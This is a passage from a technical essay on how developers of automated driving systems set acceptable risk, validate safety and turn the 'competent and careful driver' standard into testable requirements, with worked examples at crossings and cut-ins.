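ISO 26262, the standard for electrical and electronic faults, rates severity, exposure and controllability in a similar way. It assigns each hazardous event to a class with its own safety measures, but does not specify how much risk remains afterwards. Salem and colleagues think this approach worked for driver assistance because the driver could overrule the system, so the driver's abilities served as the reference for accepted risk. An ADS has no such driver, and the industry has no established list of sufficient measures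 for it. Salem and colleagues therefore want developers to write down the estimated risk, the accepted risk and how much each measure reduces the difference between the two.

The engineer Noah Goodall argues that a set of rules may only show that its rules conflict, whereas comparing risks always yields a recommended action.

### The two loops of the Risk Management Core

Salem and colleagues' method, the Risk Management Core, starts from a catalogue of scenarios, some knowledge of what causes accidents, and an acceptance criterion that the developer must obtain elsewhere. The developer then works through two loops. The first deals with harm the car could cause by doing exactly what the specification requires, and the second with harm it could cause by departing from the specification.

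| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| T | Target behaviour | Follow the lane at 50 km/h |
| H | Hazardous behaviour | Drive too fast to stop for someone who steps out |
| T ∩ H | Behaviour that is both specified and hazardous | Pass parked cars at 50 km/h, as specified |
| H \ T | Hazardous behaviour that departs from the specification | Pass at 50 km/h although the specification says 30 |
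| r_beh,t | Risk from T ∩ H | |
| r_beh,d | Risk from H \ T | |
| r_rac | Highest acceptable risk | |

The first loop has five steps:

1. The team writes the target behaviour as facts and rules, and lists the known hazards in a log.
2. It searches each scenario for hazardous behaviour that the specification itself requires, and estimates the risk, r_beh,t.
3. If r_beh,t is greater than r_rac, the team sets a safety goal. The goal states how much the risk must fall and how reliably the safety measure must work.
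4. The team writes behavioural safety requirements that meet the goal. If these are not feasible, it looks for another measure, such as removing some streets from the ODD.
5. It adds the measures to the specification and repeats the analysis, because a change can create new hazards.

Once r_beh,t is acceptable, the team starts the second loop and asks how the car might depart from the specification. Guide words such as "not", "early" and "late" help here. Applied to a stop at a crossing, they suggest a car that does not stop or that stops too late. The team estimates the risk of these deviations and reduces it until

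r_beh,t + r_beh,d < r_rac

Any safety mechanism it adds along the way goes back through the first loop.

The specification should be checked first because better sensors cannot correct a flaw in it. Both kinds of risk also count towards the same limit, since they are added together. If the specified behaviour accounts for 90% of the acceptable risk, only 10% is left for all deviations from it, such as missed pedestrians and late braking.

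Adding the two risks assumes that each can be expressed as a single number. Salem and colleagues admit that real risks have more dimensions, and they leave open how to weigh a broken leg against a death. The method also covers only the scenarios in the catalogue, so, as Nolte and colleagues point out, some risk from unforeseen situations always remains.

### The pedestrian away from the markings, in numbers

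Salem and colleagues tried the method on the German crossing, where the first set of rules let the car hit a pedestrian who crossed away from the markings. This behaviour belongs to T ∩ H because the car was following its specification.

The risk estimate is for a hypothetical fleet of 1,000 automated vans that operate in Berlin for 22 hours a day. It assumes that each van has three near misses with pedestrians at crossings per year and that one in 3,000 is fatal, which gives one death a year for the whole fleet. The acceptance criterion is a positive risk balance, meaning less risk than with human drivers. The figures for human drivers come from Berlin's traffic statistics.

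| | Automated vans (assumed) | Human drivers in Berlin |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian deaths at crossings | 1 a year | 1 in six years |
| Driving time per year | about 8 million hours | about 359 million hours |
| Deaths per hour of driving | 1.25 × 10⁻⁷ | 4.64 × 10⁻¹⁰ |

The vans' risk is about 270 times the acceptable level. The team therefore sets the goal of preventing collisions with vulnerable road users at crossings. It adds a requirement that the car reliably detect whether pedestrians near a crossing intend to cross, using the traffic context as well as their position. With this requirement, the car stops in both scenarios and the first loop ends. For the second loop, Salem and colleagues name one deviation, a car that fails to stop because it did not detect the pedestrian, but they do not estimate its risk.

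They stress that the numbers only illustrate the method. Even so, the example's requirement is less precise than its goal, because it uses the word "reliably" without specifying a rate. To reduce the risk by a factor of 270, the new function would have to prevent all but one in 270 of the fatal collisions. A function that works 99% of the time would not be good enough. The new function could also add risk, because needless braking might cause rear-end collisions.

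It is obvious without calculation that a car should not drive into a pedestrian in plain view. Estimates of risk are more useful for the parked cars, where there may be no pedestrian and slowing down makes every trip longer.

### A pedestrian steps out between parked cars

Suppose the specification allows the car to pass a row of parked cars at 50 km/h. A pedestrian steps out 15 m ahead. The car reacts after 0.5 s and brakes at 6 m/s². These values are illustrative.

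At 50 km/h, or 13.9 m/s, the car travels 6.9 m before it starts to brake. Braking to a standstill takes another 13.9²/(2 × 6) = 16.1 m, so the car needs about 23 m to stop, but the pedestrian is only 15 m away. With 8.1 m left for braking, the car reaches the pedestrian at √(13.9² − 2 × 6 × 8.1) = 9.8 m/s, or about 35 km/h.

The highest speed from which the car can stop in time is

v = −a·t + √(a²t² + 2·a·d)

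where *a* is the braking deceleration, *t* the reaction time and *d* the distance at which the pedestrian appears. For this example it gives 10.7 m/s, or about 39 km/h. The table repeats the calculation for other distances and adds the time the car would need for 1 km of street at the safe speed. At 50 km/h, it needs 72 s.

| Pedestrian appears | Impact speed from 50 km/h | Highest speed that avoids the collision | Time for 1 km at that speed |
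|---|---|---|---|
| 20 m ahead | 22 km/h | 46 km/h | 78 s |
| 15 m ahead | 35 km/h | 39 km/h | 93 s |
| 10 m ahead | 45 km/h | 30 km/h | 120 s |
| 5 m ahead | 50 km/h | 19 km/h | 188 s |

Small differences in approach speed have a large effect on impact speed. With the pedestrian 15 m ahead, a car that approaches at 40 km/h instead of 50 hits them at 11 km/h instead of 35. With the same reaction time and braking, a car that slowed from 17 to 6 mph, as the robotaxi did in the Santa Monica crash, would have had about 8 m when the child appeared, and would have stopped in time from about 16 mph. The robotaxi's actual reaction time and braking would change this rough estimate, but the estimate shows why investigators care about the car's speed before the child came into view.

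To turn the calculation into a requirement, the developer has to choose the distance at which a person might step out. Beside a continuous row of parked cars, there is nearly always a gap closer than 15 m, so a limit of 39 km/h accepts some risk to anyone who steps out nearer than that. For someone who appears 1 m ahead, the safe speed is about 6 km/h, which is walking pace and impractical on any street with parked cars.

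The requirement might then read: "While passing objects that could hide a pedestrian within 2 m of its path, the car must drive no faster than the speed from which it can stop within 15 m on the present road surface." That speed would be 39 km/h on a dry road, or 29 km/h if a wet surface limits braking to 3 m/s². Near a school at drop-off time, the developer could reduce the 15 m to 10 m or less. The car could also gain a little time by moving away from the parked vehicles where the lane is wide enough.

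Driving at 39 instead of 50 km/h adds 21 s per kilometre for the passengers and everyone behind them, including people on buses. Driving slowly enough to protect pedestrians who appear 5 m ahead would add nearly two minutes per kilometre. Some drivers behind would probably overtake, which creates another hazard for the team to analyse.

Road authorities already make this kind of trade-off when they set urban speed limits, implicitly weighing risk against traffic flow (*An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, 2022). Germany's regulation on approving and operating automated vehicles is less realistic. Nolte and colleagues note that one clause forbids any negative effect on road safety or traffic flow and any danger to life and limb. Taken literally, the clause would prohibit both the 50 km/h and the 39 km/h version of the car.

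### Four ways to set the acceptable level

A developer cannot use the Risk Management Core to determine whether 39 km/h is slow enough without a value for r_rac. The most popular criterion, which Salem and colleagues used, is that the vehicle must be safer than human drivers on balance. This criterion is easy to explain, accident statistics provide a benchmark for it, and a fleet that meets it should reduce total harm.

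Comparing an automated vehicle with human drivers is only fair if both drive under the same conditions. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) warns against using a national fatality rate for a vehicle with a limited ODD. A shuttle confined to streets with a 30 km/h limit would look misleadingly safe beside figures that include country roads at night. The developer also has to specify how much better than human drivers the vehicle must be. Nolte and colleagues found that the German regulation implies "as good as human drivers" in one place and "better than human drivers" in another.

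A second approach sets a maximum rate of harm that doesn't depend on how well people drive, so the limit doesn't loosen if human driving gets worse. One version, minimum endogenous mortality, derives the limit from the natural death rate of the age group least likely to die. Developers can also apply a limit to a single manoeuvre. In *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, the car may choose a path above the maximum acceptable risk only if it has no other option. These limits are hard to apply because no society has agreed on the number and the car has to estimate its own risk accurately in a fraction of a second.

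Risk can also shift from one group to another without showing in the totals, which is why Koopman and Widen proposed a constraint on pedestrian deaths. A "no worse for any group" criterion would stop a developer from making passengers more comfortable by putting pedestrians at greater risk. But smaller groups have fewer accidents, so it takes longer to show that their risk has not risen. If pedestrians account for one in five road deaths, a test of pedestrian deaths needs about five times as much driving as a test of all deaths. A strict version of the criterion could also block a vehicle that would save many lives but slightly raise the risk for one small group.

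Under the last approach, reviewers judge each event separately by whether the car could and should have avoided the harm. UN Regulation No. 157, an earlier regulation on automated lane keeping, uses the idea of "reasonably foreseeable and preventable" collisions. Reviewers can apply this test after a single crash, and the result often shows what to fix. However, they judge with hindsight and may overlook a pattern. Suppose a robotaxi brakes so abruptly that other cars run into it every week. Reviewers might blame the driver behind each time, and only the total number of crashes would show that the robotaxi's behaviour is a problem.

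ISO 21448 allows developers to choose among several principles for deciding what risk is acceptable, which *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) summarises. One of them, ALARP, is to reduce risk as far as is reasonably practicable. It supplements the other criteria well because developers who have met the limits those criteria set must still reduce risk further where practicable. If driving at 30 km/h near a school prevents serious injuries and delays passengers by half a minute, the developer should adopt that speed even if the fleet is already safer than human drivers.

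### How much driving would prove it

A developer who has a criterion still needs a validation target, a test result that would show that the vehicle meets it. Betschinske and colleagues derive one for test driving on public roads. They begin by assuming that the vehicle is too dangerous, and look for the amount of driving without a single harmful event that would make this assumption implausible:

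τ = −ln(α) / A_H

*A_H* is the highest acceptable rate of harm, *α* is the accepted probability that a vehicle that is too dangerous passes by luck, and *τ* is the distance or time the test must cover. For *α* = 5%, −ln(α) is about 3, so the test must last about three times as long as the average interval between harmful events at the highest acceptable rate.

At the acceptable rate of 4.64 × 10⁻¹⁰ deaths per hour, *τ* for the Berlin vans is about 6.5 billion hours. The fleet of 1,000 vans would need about 800 years to accumulate those hours, and a single death at a crossing would fail the test. The developer could not then simply extend the test, because repeated attempts raise the chance of passing by luck. A vehicle that only just meets the criterion would fail 19 times in 20, and even one ten times safer would fail about one time in four.

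The benchmark is uncertain because it is based on a single death in six years. The 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from one death in about 240 years to nearly one a year, so the acceptable rate and the length of the test also vary by a factor of more than 200. Collecting more data on human drivers would help, but streets, cars and driving habits would change in the meantime.

One way to shorten the test is to count hazardous behaviour instead of deaths, since most dangerous mistakes hurt nobody. ISO 21448 does this by multiplying probabilities:

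A_H = P(severe | uncontrollable) · P(uncontrollable | exposed) · P(exposed | hazardous behaviour) · R_HB

Here *R_HB* is the acceptable rate of the hazardous behaviour. Suppose, using invented figures, that when a van fails to stop for someone who wants to cross, the person is in its path in one case in 100. Half of the people in its path cannot get out of the way, and one in ten of those who cannot dies. That is one death per 2,000 failures, so the acceptable rate of failures is 2,000 times the acceptable rate of deaths, and the test shortens from 800 years to about five months.

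The proof now depends mostly on the three probabilities. If a person is actually in the van's path in one failure out of ten, the fleet can pass the test and still kill ten times as many people as the criterion allows. Betschinske and colleagues add that such probabilities may depend on the vehicle. For instance, a faster van makes a collision more severe, so a developer can't safely reuse the figure from a slower one.

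Developers can also assess separately how often a triggering condition occurs and how the car responds to it. For the parked cars, they could use recordings from ordinary vehicles to estimate how often people step out, and tests with dummies to estimate how often the car then fails to stop. If they are 97.5% confident in each estimate, they can be at least 95% confident in the combined result. They still have to show that the recordings and dummy tests represent conditions on the streets where the car will drive. For example, people might step out more readily in front of a robotaxi if they trust it to stop.

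Betschinske and colleagues examined ten ways of reducing the test effort, including simulation and scenario-based testing. All had gaps or other substantial shortcomings, and none could fully replace driving on real roads. The ratings are subjective, but the arithmetic makes it hard to believe that any developer has directly measured a very low death rate before putting a vehicle on the market. Any claim of such a rate depends on models, less serious accidents and assumptions, so *State of the Art Study of the Safety Argumentation Frameworks* (2023) is right to treat "safe enough" as an argument and not just a number.

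### An avoidable crash in a good record

Waymo defended its car in Santa Monica by citing a model in which a fully attentive human driver would probably have hit the child at a higher speed, as Ramesh reported for the American Bazaar. This is good evidence about how the car responded once the child was visible, but it doesn't settle whether the car should have been travelling at 17 mph beside double-parked vehicles with children nearby. A careful human might have slowed down earlier, and a comparison that starts both drivers at the same speed leaves this out.

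A low overall injury rate would not make the risk to this child acceptable either. The child did not benefit from the injuries that robotaxis prevented elsewhere, and was exposed to the risk without being asked. Courts likewise hold a human driver liable for speeding past a school, even after thirty years of clean driving. If the developer can prevent the next such crash by making the car drive a little slower near schools, a low injury rate is no reason to refuse, because the change would lower the rate further.

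One crash is not enough reason to condemn a fleet. Some collisions are unavoidable at any speed that keeps traffic moving, and withdrawing a fleet that is safer than human drivers would send its passengers back to more dangerous cars. It is more useful to ask whether the developer could have foreseen the situation and prevented the harm at a reasonable cost. For example, a developer can easily foresee double-parked cars outside a school at drop-off time.

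Waymo engineers Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues (2025) accept judgements based on both totals and single events, and in *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* they call the opposition between the two a "false choice". They describe twelve criteria that Waymo reviews before it approves new software. One compares predicted collision rates, sorted by severity, with a human benchmark. Others cover simulated conflicts, compliance with traffic rules, and risks to pedestrians and cyclists. Another covers impeded progress, counting improper stops and slow driving, so a release cannot score well just because it drives too cautiously.

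No criterion formally outranks the others. Senior staff combine the results in a qualitative judgement, and a company safety board makes the decision. Single events have blocked releases. This process seems sensible, but Favarò and colleagues do not publish the targets, so an outsider cannot check how much risk to pedestrians the board accepts. They say that industry and regulators will have to agree on minimum benchmarks. The new UN rules don't supply them, since the global regulation avoids a single numerical measure (Sidley Austin, *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles*, 2026). Koopman and Widen similarly criticise an industry white paper because its definition of acceptable risk seemed to give developers an outsized vote.

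The two kinds of judgement can still conflict. Suppose new software would prevent 20 injuries a year but make the car drive slightly too fast past parked vehicles, and fixing this will take three months. A developer judging by total injuries should release it now, but one judging by the single crash that might follow should wait. Favarò and colleagues point to a third option, which is to approve the release with conditions. Until the fix is ready, the developer could use the software only on streets without parked cars, or keep it away from schools at drop-off time. Approval can also limit the fleet's mileage, but that only reduces how many people encounter the car, not the risk to each of them.

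## Turning "competent and careful" into pass or fail tests

UN Regulation No. 185 requires an ADS to be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. No instrument can show whether an ADS meets that standard, whereas a tester can check a limit of 39 km/h beside parked cars with a speed sensor. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents carmakers in the United States, raised this problem four months before the UN vote. It wanted requirements that can be assessed and verified, and named the competent and careful driver clause as a concern.

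### Competent at what, and careful compared with whom

*The Application of Driver Models in the Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2023), a research survey, takes "careful" to mean noticing risks in time and "competent" to mean excellent driving ability. Ordinary traffic requires little of this ability, so the survey favours measuring it in critical scenarios. By these definitions, slowing down before a row of parked cars is careful, and stopping in time when a child runs out is competent. A car can be competent without being careful, as Waymo's car may have been in Santa Monica.

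Regulators differ on which human drivers automated vehicles should be compared with. According to the Department for Transport, the Dutch vehicle authority RDW is considering defining the driver, for automated lane keeping, as someone skilled enough to enter the training programme for driving examiners. Under the department's own draft safety principles, published in June 2026, any comparison with human drivers in Britain should use people who are unimpaired, undistracted and follow the traffic rules. The Dutch definition would presumably exclude many people who meet the British one.

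The result of a test also depends on which measure of danger it uses. Researchers often use time to collision, which is the gap between two vehicles divided by the speed at which it is closing. If a car follows 5 m behind a lorry at exactly the same speed, the gap is not closing, so time to collision shows no danger, although the distance does. GlobalAutoRegs summarises a test of such measures that the European Commission presented in October 2026, using recordings of 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. Distance scored 0.883 at telling crashes from normal driving and time to collision scored 0.832, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. A pass mark based on either measure alone would therefore fail some safe driving and pass some dangerous driving.

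### What the UN guidance settles

A passage in the regulation's draft guidance, which the United Kingdom proposed on 31 May 2026, explains how manufacturers may apply the phrase "competent and careful". According to GlobalAutoRegs, it allows two kinds of approach. A reference-driver approach puts a model of a human driver into the same scenario as the ADS and compares the results. A behaviour-based approach lists what a good driver does and tests whether the ADS does it.

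A revision in July kept both and let manufacturers combine them. It also added a condition that manufacturers should select, process and interpret data about human drivers appropriately, according to GlobalAutoRegs. This condition is welcome because a developer could otherwise make its vehicle look good by comparing it with tired drivers.

The drafting group settled nearly 60 changes to the guidance that month. WP.29 received the revised text in November but has not yet adopted it, so the official regulation still has only draft guidance. In September, the United Kingdom also pointed out that the regulation itself has no provisions for assessing some of its requirements. Manufacturers who want approval in 2027 will have to propose many of the pass marks themselves.

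### A model driver who decides which collisions were avoidable

UN Regulation No. 157, on automated lane keeping, already uses reference drivers. It requires the car to avoid a collision under stated conditions. When another vehicle cuts in, one condition is that its sideways movement was visible for at least 0.72 s, according to a copy of the original text on Lexploria, a legal research site. Outside these conditions, the car must do at least as well as a competent and careful driver could.

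An annex by UNECE, the UN's economic commission for Europe, provides two computer models of a competent and careful driver as guidance. They cover vehicles that cut in, vehicles that leave the lane and reveal an obstacle, and vehicles ahead that brake suddenly. If the model driver avoids the crash in simulation, the crash counts as preventable and the automated car must avoid it too. If the model driver crashes, the automated car may crash too, although UNECE expects it to avoid some of these collisions.

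For a cut-in, the models work as follows. Both can only brake, not steer.

| | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Notices the other car when | it is more than 0.375 m from the centre of its lane | its path seems likely to meet the automated car's path |
| Brakes if | time to collision is under 2 s | the gap is shorter than a calculated safe distance |
| Delay | 0.4 s to evaluate the risk and 0.75 s to start braking | a reaction time included in the safe distance |
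| Braking | 7.6 m/s², reached after 0.6 s | up to 4 m/s² as a precaution, up to 6 m/s² if a crash is imminent |

Suppose an automated car is travelling at 90 km/h (25 m/s) when a car from the next lane cuts in front of it at 54 km/h (15 m/s), so the gap closes at 10 m/s. The first model starts timing when the other car is 0.375 m off centre.

1. For 1.15 s the model driver does not brake, and the gap shrinks by 11.5 m.
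2. Over the next 0.6 s, braking builds up to 7.6 m/s². The gap shrinks by another 5.5 m, and the difference in speed falls to 7.7 m/s.
3. At full braking, the model driver needs a further 7.7²/(2 × 7.6) = 3.9 m to match the other car's speed.

The model driver therefore needs a gap of about 21 m. If the other car cuts in 25 m ahead, the crash is preventable, and an automated car that crashes fails the test. At 18 m, the model driver hits the other car with a speed difference of about 24 km/h, so the crash counts as unpreventable. But an automated car that starts braking after 0.5 s instead of 1.15 s needs only about 14.5 m. It could avoid the crash at 18 m, yet it would still pass if it didn't. Because a car can pass a human benchmark without using abilities that humans lack, a developer should treat the benchmark as a minimum.

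The second model first compares the time the other car needs to reach the automated car's path with the time the automated car needs to get completely past the other car, plus 0.1 s. Suppose the cars are each 4.5 m long, their sides are 1.7 m apart, and the other car moves sideways at 1 m/s. It needs 1.7 s to reach the path. With a gap of 25 m, the automated car needs (25 + 4.5 + 4.5)/10 + 0.1 = 3.5 s. Because the first time is shorter, the model detects a possible conflict as soon as the other car starts to move sideways, without waiting for it to be 0.375 m off centre. It would do the same at only 0.5 m/s, a sideways speed that a driver wandering within the lane might briefly reach.

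### Waymo's attentive driver

Waymo compares its cars with the NIEON model of an attentive driver. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022) explains how the company sets the model driver's response time. In the first UN model, the delay is always 1.15 s. In NIEON it depends on the ramp-up time, which is how long the conflict takes to develop. Waymo's researchers fitted a straight line to human drivers' responses:

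response time = intercept + slope × ramp-up time

With invented values of 0.4 s for the intercept and 0.7 for the slope, the driver responds after 0.75 s to a conflict that develops in 0.5 s, and after 1.8 s to one that develops in 2 s. This seems more realistic than a fixed delay, since a sudden swerve is less ambiguous than a slow drift.

Waymo can make the test stricter by lowering the intercept, which is similar to choosing quicker people as the benchmark. It uses a lower intercept for conflicts with pedestrians, cyclists and other vulnerable road users than for those with vehicles. Lowering the intercept by 0.2 s makes a model driver at 40 km/h start braking 2.2 m earlier. Waymo bases these choices on the minimum level of risk it considers acceptable, so an authority reviewing its safety case should ask for the intercepts and the reasons for them.

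### How the UN models compare with people

*Validation of human benchmark models for Automated Driving System approval* (Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman, 2024) tested both UN models against human drivers who had narrowly avoided a crash. The data came from SHRP2, a study that recorded more than 3,000 volunteers on public roads in six US regions over two years. An earlier project had extracted 685 cut-in events, reviewed 209 and kept 51. It excluded events with distracted drivers, drivers who steered instead of braking, very slow traffic or curved roads. Olleja and colleagues removed 13 more, mostly because of poor video, which left 38 near-crashes.

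They reconstructed each event by marking the other car in the video, and corrected the distances with radar where they could. In a simulation, they then removed the human driver's reaction by holding that driver's car at a constant speed from the moment it had begun to slow. One of the model drivers took over as soon as the model triggered braking, while the other car followed its recorded path. The researchers also ran every event without braking. This ended in a crash in 24 of the 38 events, so the other 14 could not show whether a model avoids crashes.

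| | Human drivers | First UN model | Second UN model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crashes in the 24 events that needed a reaction | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Start of braking compared with the human (median) | | 0.5 s later | 0.7 s earlier |
| Direction of the difference | | later in 27 of 34 events | earlier in 28 of 38 events |
| Began braking while the other car was still in its own lane | 63% | 35% | 71% |

The first model did not brake in four events, none of which ended in a crash. Its three crashes all involved a car that moved sideways quickly. This fits the model's design, in which the driver starts braking a fixed time after the other car reaches a fixed position. At a sideways speed of 2 m/s, the other car in the example above would be almost a metre into the automated car's path before the model driver started braking. Human drivers apparently respond to the speed of the sideways movement.

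The second model braked more than two seconds before the human in five events, and once when the other car was still two lanes away. Olleja and colleagues cite similar results from *Driver models for the definition of safety requirements of automated vehicles* (Mattas, Albano and colleagues, 2022), which tried both models on everyday German motorway traffic. There, the second model often reacted to vehicles that never crossed the lane marking.

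Three crashes in 24 events is weak evidence of how often the first model fails, since the 95% confidence interval is about 3% to 32%. The human drivers avoided every crash partly because the sample included only near-crashes, although only 3 of the original 685 events were crashes. The evidence for the differences in timing is stronger. Two-thirds of the drivers in the sample were under 35, about twice the share among US licence holders, and the researchers think the group drove no better than average and perhaps worse. They cannot be sure, because leaving out distracted drivers would make the group better. If they are right, a competent and careful driver should have braked earlier than these people did, but the first model braked later.

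An authority that relies on the first model may therefore classify as unpreventable some crashes that fairly ordinary drivers avoid, and approve a car that has them. The second model can make the test too strict, because it may slow down for a slight drift and so avoid a collision when the other vehicle swerves two seconds later, which no careful human could have done. A manufacturer who tuned a car to match this model might produce one that brakes whenever a vehicle in the next lane drifts slightly, which would surprise the drivers behind.

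Olleja and colleagues want regulators to validate such models on both crashes and near-crashes, and to check both when the model brakes and whether it crashes. They recommend adding a measure of urgency, such as sideways speed, and mention NIEON as a design worth considering. They also note that Regulation No. 157 gives no source for values like 0.375 m and 0.75 s, although an industry document from Japan gives some background. Without such checks, plausible driver models can fail badly. *A human factors approach to validating driver models for interaction-aware automated vehicles* (2021) trained a published model on 3,279 human lane changes and then tested it in the same conditions. The model crashed or left the road in 41.7% of cases.

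### Splitting good driving into competencies

A reference driver can only be compared with the ADS once a conflict has started. *Towards a Universal Evaluation Model for Careful and Competent Autonomous Driving* (Reddy, Nassif and colleagues, 2024) criticises simulation tests for this focus on collision avoidance. It proposes a framework that links behavioural competencies with evaluation criteria, both for single scenarios and for the vehicle's overall behaviour, so that authorities can also use it after approval.

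To test a competency, a developer needs the conditions under which it applies, something to measure and a threshold. For example, "keeps a safe distance from cyclists" might become "when overtaking a cyclist in a town (condition), the vehicle leaves a sideways gap (measure) of at least 1.5 m (threshold)".

Britain is moving in this direction. The Department for Transport sorted the behaviour people associate with careful and competent driving into five categories: controlling the vehicle, dealing with hazards, obeying traffic rules, interacting with other road users and adapting to conditions. It based most of its ten draft principles on these categories and consulted on the draft until 9 September 2026. The agency that runs the British driving test has also worked with the vehicle approval authority to adapt the examiners' assessment framework to automated vehicles, starting with commercial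 pilot schemes.

The department decided against a numerical target, such as a set percentage reduction in collisions. Early fleets will be too small to produce statistically significant results, and collision figures arrive too late to help decide whether to authorise a vehicle. In their report on the British workshops, Csuvar, Houghton and colleagues had recommended detailed outcome measures for vehicles in service. The two positions are compatible, because outcomes measured after approval can show whether the behaviours were the right ones.

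That check is necessary because the department assumes that vehicles which behave like careful and competent drivers will, as a group, be as safe as those drivers. Driving examiners make a similar assumption when they watch a learner for less than an hour. It works fairly well for people, because someone who can handle one roundabout can usually handle the next. But software that has handled twenty roundabouts can fail at the twenty-first because the lane markings are worn, so a competency test for an ADS needs many more variations than a human driving test.

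### "Approach the crossing considerately"

Under the seventh British draft principle, vehicles should be considerate around pedestrians. Suppose a developer has to turn this into a test for a zebra crossing. An adult stands within 1 m of the kerb beside the markings and faces the road. The road is dry, and the car approaches at 40 km/h. All thresholds here are illustrative.

The developer first sets a speed profile that lets the pedestrian see early that the car is slowing down. Braking at a gentle 2 m/s², the car needs 11.1²/(2 × 2) = 31 m to stop. Its highest permitted speed at a distance *s* from the stopping point is √(2 × 2 × *s*).

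| Distance to the stopping point | Highest speed |
|---|---|
| 31 m | 40 km/h |
| 20 m | 32 km/h |
| 10 m | 23 km/h |
| 5 m | 16 km/h |

The stopping point is 2 m before the markings, and the car may stop up to 2 m short of it. A car that stops any closer looms over the person crossing, but if it stops much further back, the person may not realise it has stopped for them.

The car then waits until the pedestrian has left the road. If nobody has stepped out after 8 s, it may move off at no more than 10 km/h, and must stop again if the person moves towards the road. The 8 s limit is a compromise between giving someone with a walking frame time to trust the car and set off, and delaying passengers when a pedestrian is only standing there reading messages. Drivers behind must also wait, but a British proposal for the UN guidance, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, treats slowing for traffic lights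 and similar interactions as normal even if others must adapt their speed, and a short wait at a crossing seems comparable.

The profile works only if the car detects the pedestrian at least 36 m before the stopping point, assuming a reaction time of 0.5 s. If the pedestrian reaches the kerb when the car is closer than that, the developer could allow braking at up to 3 m/s², which is enough from 26 m. If the car is closer than 26 m, the requirement must state whether the car brakes harder or carries on, and in either case the car must not hit the pedestrian.

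A car can pass this test and still frighten people. Suppose it is travelling at 15 km/h behind a cyclist, who turns off 33 m before the stopping point. The car accelerates to 30 km/h over the next 13 m, then brakes gently and stops at the stopping point, staying within the profile throughout. But the pedestrian sees a car speed up towards the crossing and may well step back from the kerb. The developer can forbid any increase in speed while someone is waiting, but the car might still stop perfectly and then creep forward as soon as the pedestrian reaches the far pavement, just as a second pedestrian arrives.

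The numbers also don't cover what people get from a driver's nod, or whether a blind pedestrian can tell that a quiet electric car has stopped. A child may need a longer wait than an adult. There would always be another gap to fix with a threshold, so it makes sense to keep one test that asks people directly. The developer could invite pedestrians to a closed track, have the car approach while they stand behind a barrier, and require that nine out of ten rate the approach as considerate. The result would mean little if only the company's engineers took part. A European Commission proposal for the UN guidance calls for people who act as other road users in tests to represent a broad range of real behaviour, and encourages manufacturers to justify the number of participants.

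### Producing tests from rules of the road and from sentences

Writing tests by hand for a whole traffic code takes too long. Bruto da Costa and colleagues, who helped to develop the structured English for traffic rules, derive test scenarios from the rules of the road. They can do this because a rule's IF part describes the scenario, its MUST part gives the pass criterion, and its UNLESS part lists exceptions that need their own tests.

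To build tests from the rule "IF a pedestrian crossing is ahead AND a pedestrian is less than 1 m from the kerb, you MUST give way UNLESS a police officer signals you to continue", a program can make every condition true, then change one condition at a time and try values close to each threshold.

| Crossing ahead | Pedestrian to kerb | Officer's signal | Expected result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 0.5 m | None | Give way |
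| Yes | 0.95 m | None | Give way |
| Yes | 1.05 m | None | Not covered by this rule |
| No | 0.5 m | None | Not covered by this rule |
| Yes | 0.5 m | Continue | Exception applies; the car follows the officer's signal if the way is clear |

The rule doesn't determine whether the car passes the third and fourth tests. Carelessly generated tests might require the car to drive on, and so fail one that slows down for someone standing 1.05 m from the kerb. The pass criterion has to come from other rules, such as the duties to avoid collisions and not to disrupt traffic.

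Developers can also write requirements as given-when-then sentences, a format from software testing. "Given" sets the starting conditions, "when" names an event and "then" states what an observer should see. The requirement for the crossing could be written as follows: *given* a dry road and a car approaching a zebra crossing at 40 km/h, *when* an adult stops at the kerb beside the markings while the car is 40 m from its stopping point, *then* the car stays within the speed profile, stops in the permitted area and waits until the adult has crossed. The "given" part configures the simulator, the "when" part triggers the pedestrian, and a monitor checks each item in the "then" part. A program can then vary the numbers.

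Four approach speeds, three distances and three walking speeds give 36 tests. Some of them will expose mistakes in the requirement itself. For instance, a car travelling at 50 km/h that brakes at 2 m/s² covers 7 m before it reacts and another 48 m while braking, so it cannot pass if the pedestrian appears 40 m away. The developer then has to lower the approach speed or permit firmer braking, and learning this from a simulator is much cheaper than learning it from a prototype.

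Generated tests also miss whatever the rules behind them omit. If a rule covers only people beside the markings, varying the tests will never place a pedestrian ten metres away from them, and the car will pass every test. Somebody who did not write the rules should therefore add scenarios from crash reports and street observation. The proposals for the UN guidance similarly call for judging test coverage by the operating environment, behavioural competencies, types of scenario and compliance with road rules together, because none of these is enough alone. Assessors could also choose their own tests inside, at the edge of or outside the ODD.

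### When to use which approach

A reference driver suits sudden conflicts for which there is good data on human responses, such as a cut-in on a motorway. It gives a clear pass or fail and leaves open how the car avoids the crash. Competencies suit courtesy and the driving that prevents conflicts, where there is no crash to simulate. They are also the only practical choice where nobody has validated a driver model. Given the results for cut-ins, that probably includes most encounters with pedestrians.

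Many scenarios need both tests. Suppose a child steps out 15 m ahead of a car that is passing parked vehicles at 50 km/h. A reference driver who starts at the same speed, reacts after 1 s and brakes at 7.6 m/s² hits the child at about 48 km/h, so the crash counts as unpreventable. A reference driver who starts at 30 km/h stops after about 13 m, so the same crash counts as preventable. The developer should therefore first use the competency test to decide how fast a careful driver would approach, then start the reference driver at that speed.

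The car should have to pass both tests separately. If the developer averaged the scores, excellent braking could make up for driving too fast past a school.

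## Reviewing the specification and correcting it after deployment

Tests derived from a specification inherit its mistakes, so someone who did not write it should review it before the car goes into service. A program can check whether the requirements contradict each other, but people have to judge whether the required behaviour is right. A developer can collect evidence that the specification covers most situations the car will meet, but cannot prove that it covers all of them.

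### What a reviewer can check

The reasoner that Salem and colleagues used finds contradictions. A program can also run through combinations of conditions and list the scenes in which the rules forbid every manoeuvre. Suppose a car is first in line at a red light on a narrow street, and a fire engine comes up behind it. If the car must make way but may neither cross the stop line nor mount the pavement, it has no permitted manoeuvre, and the specification writers have to permit one.

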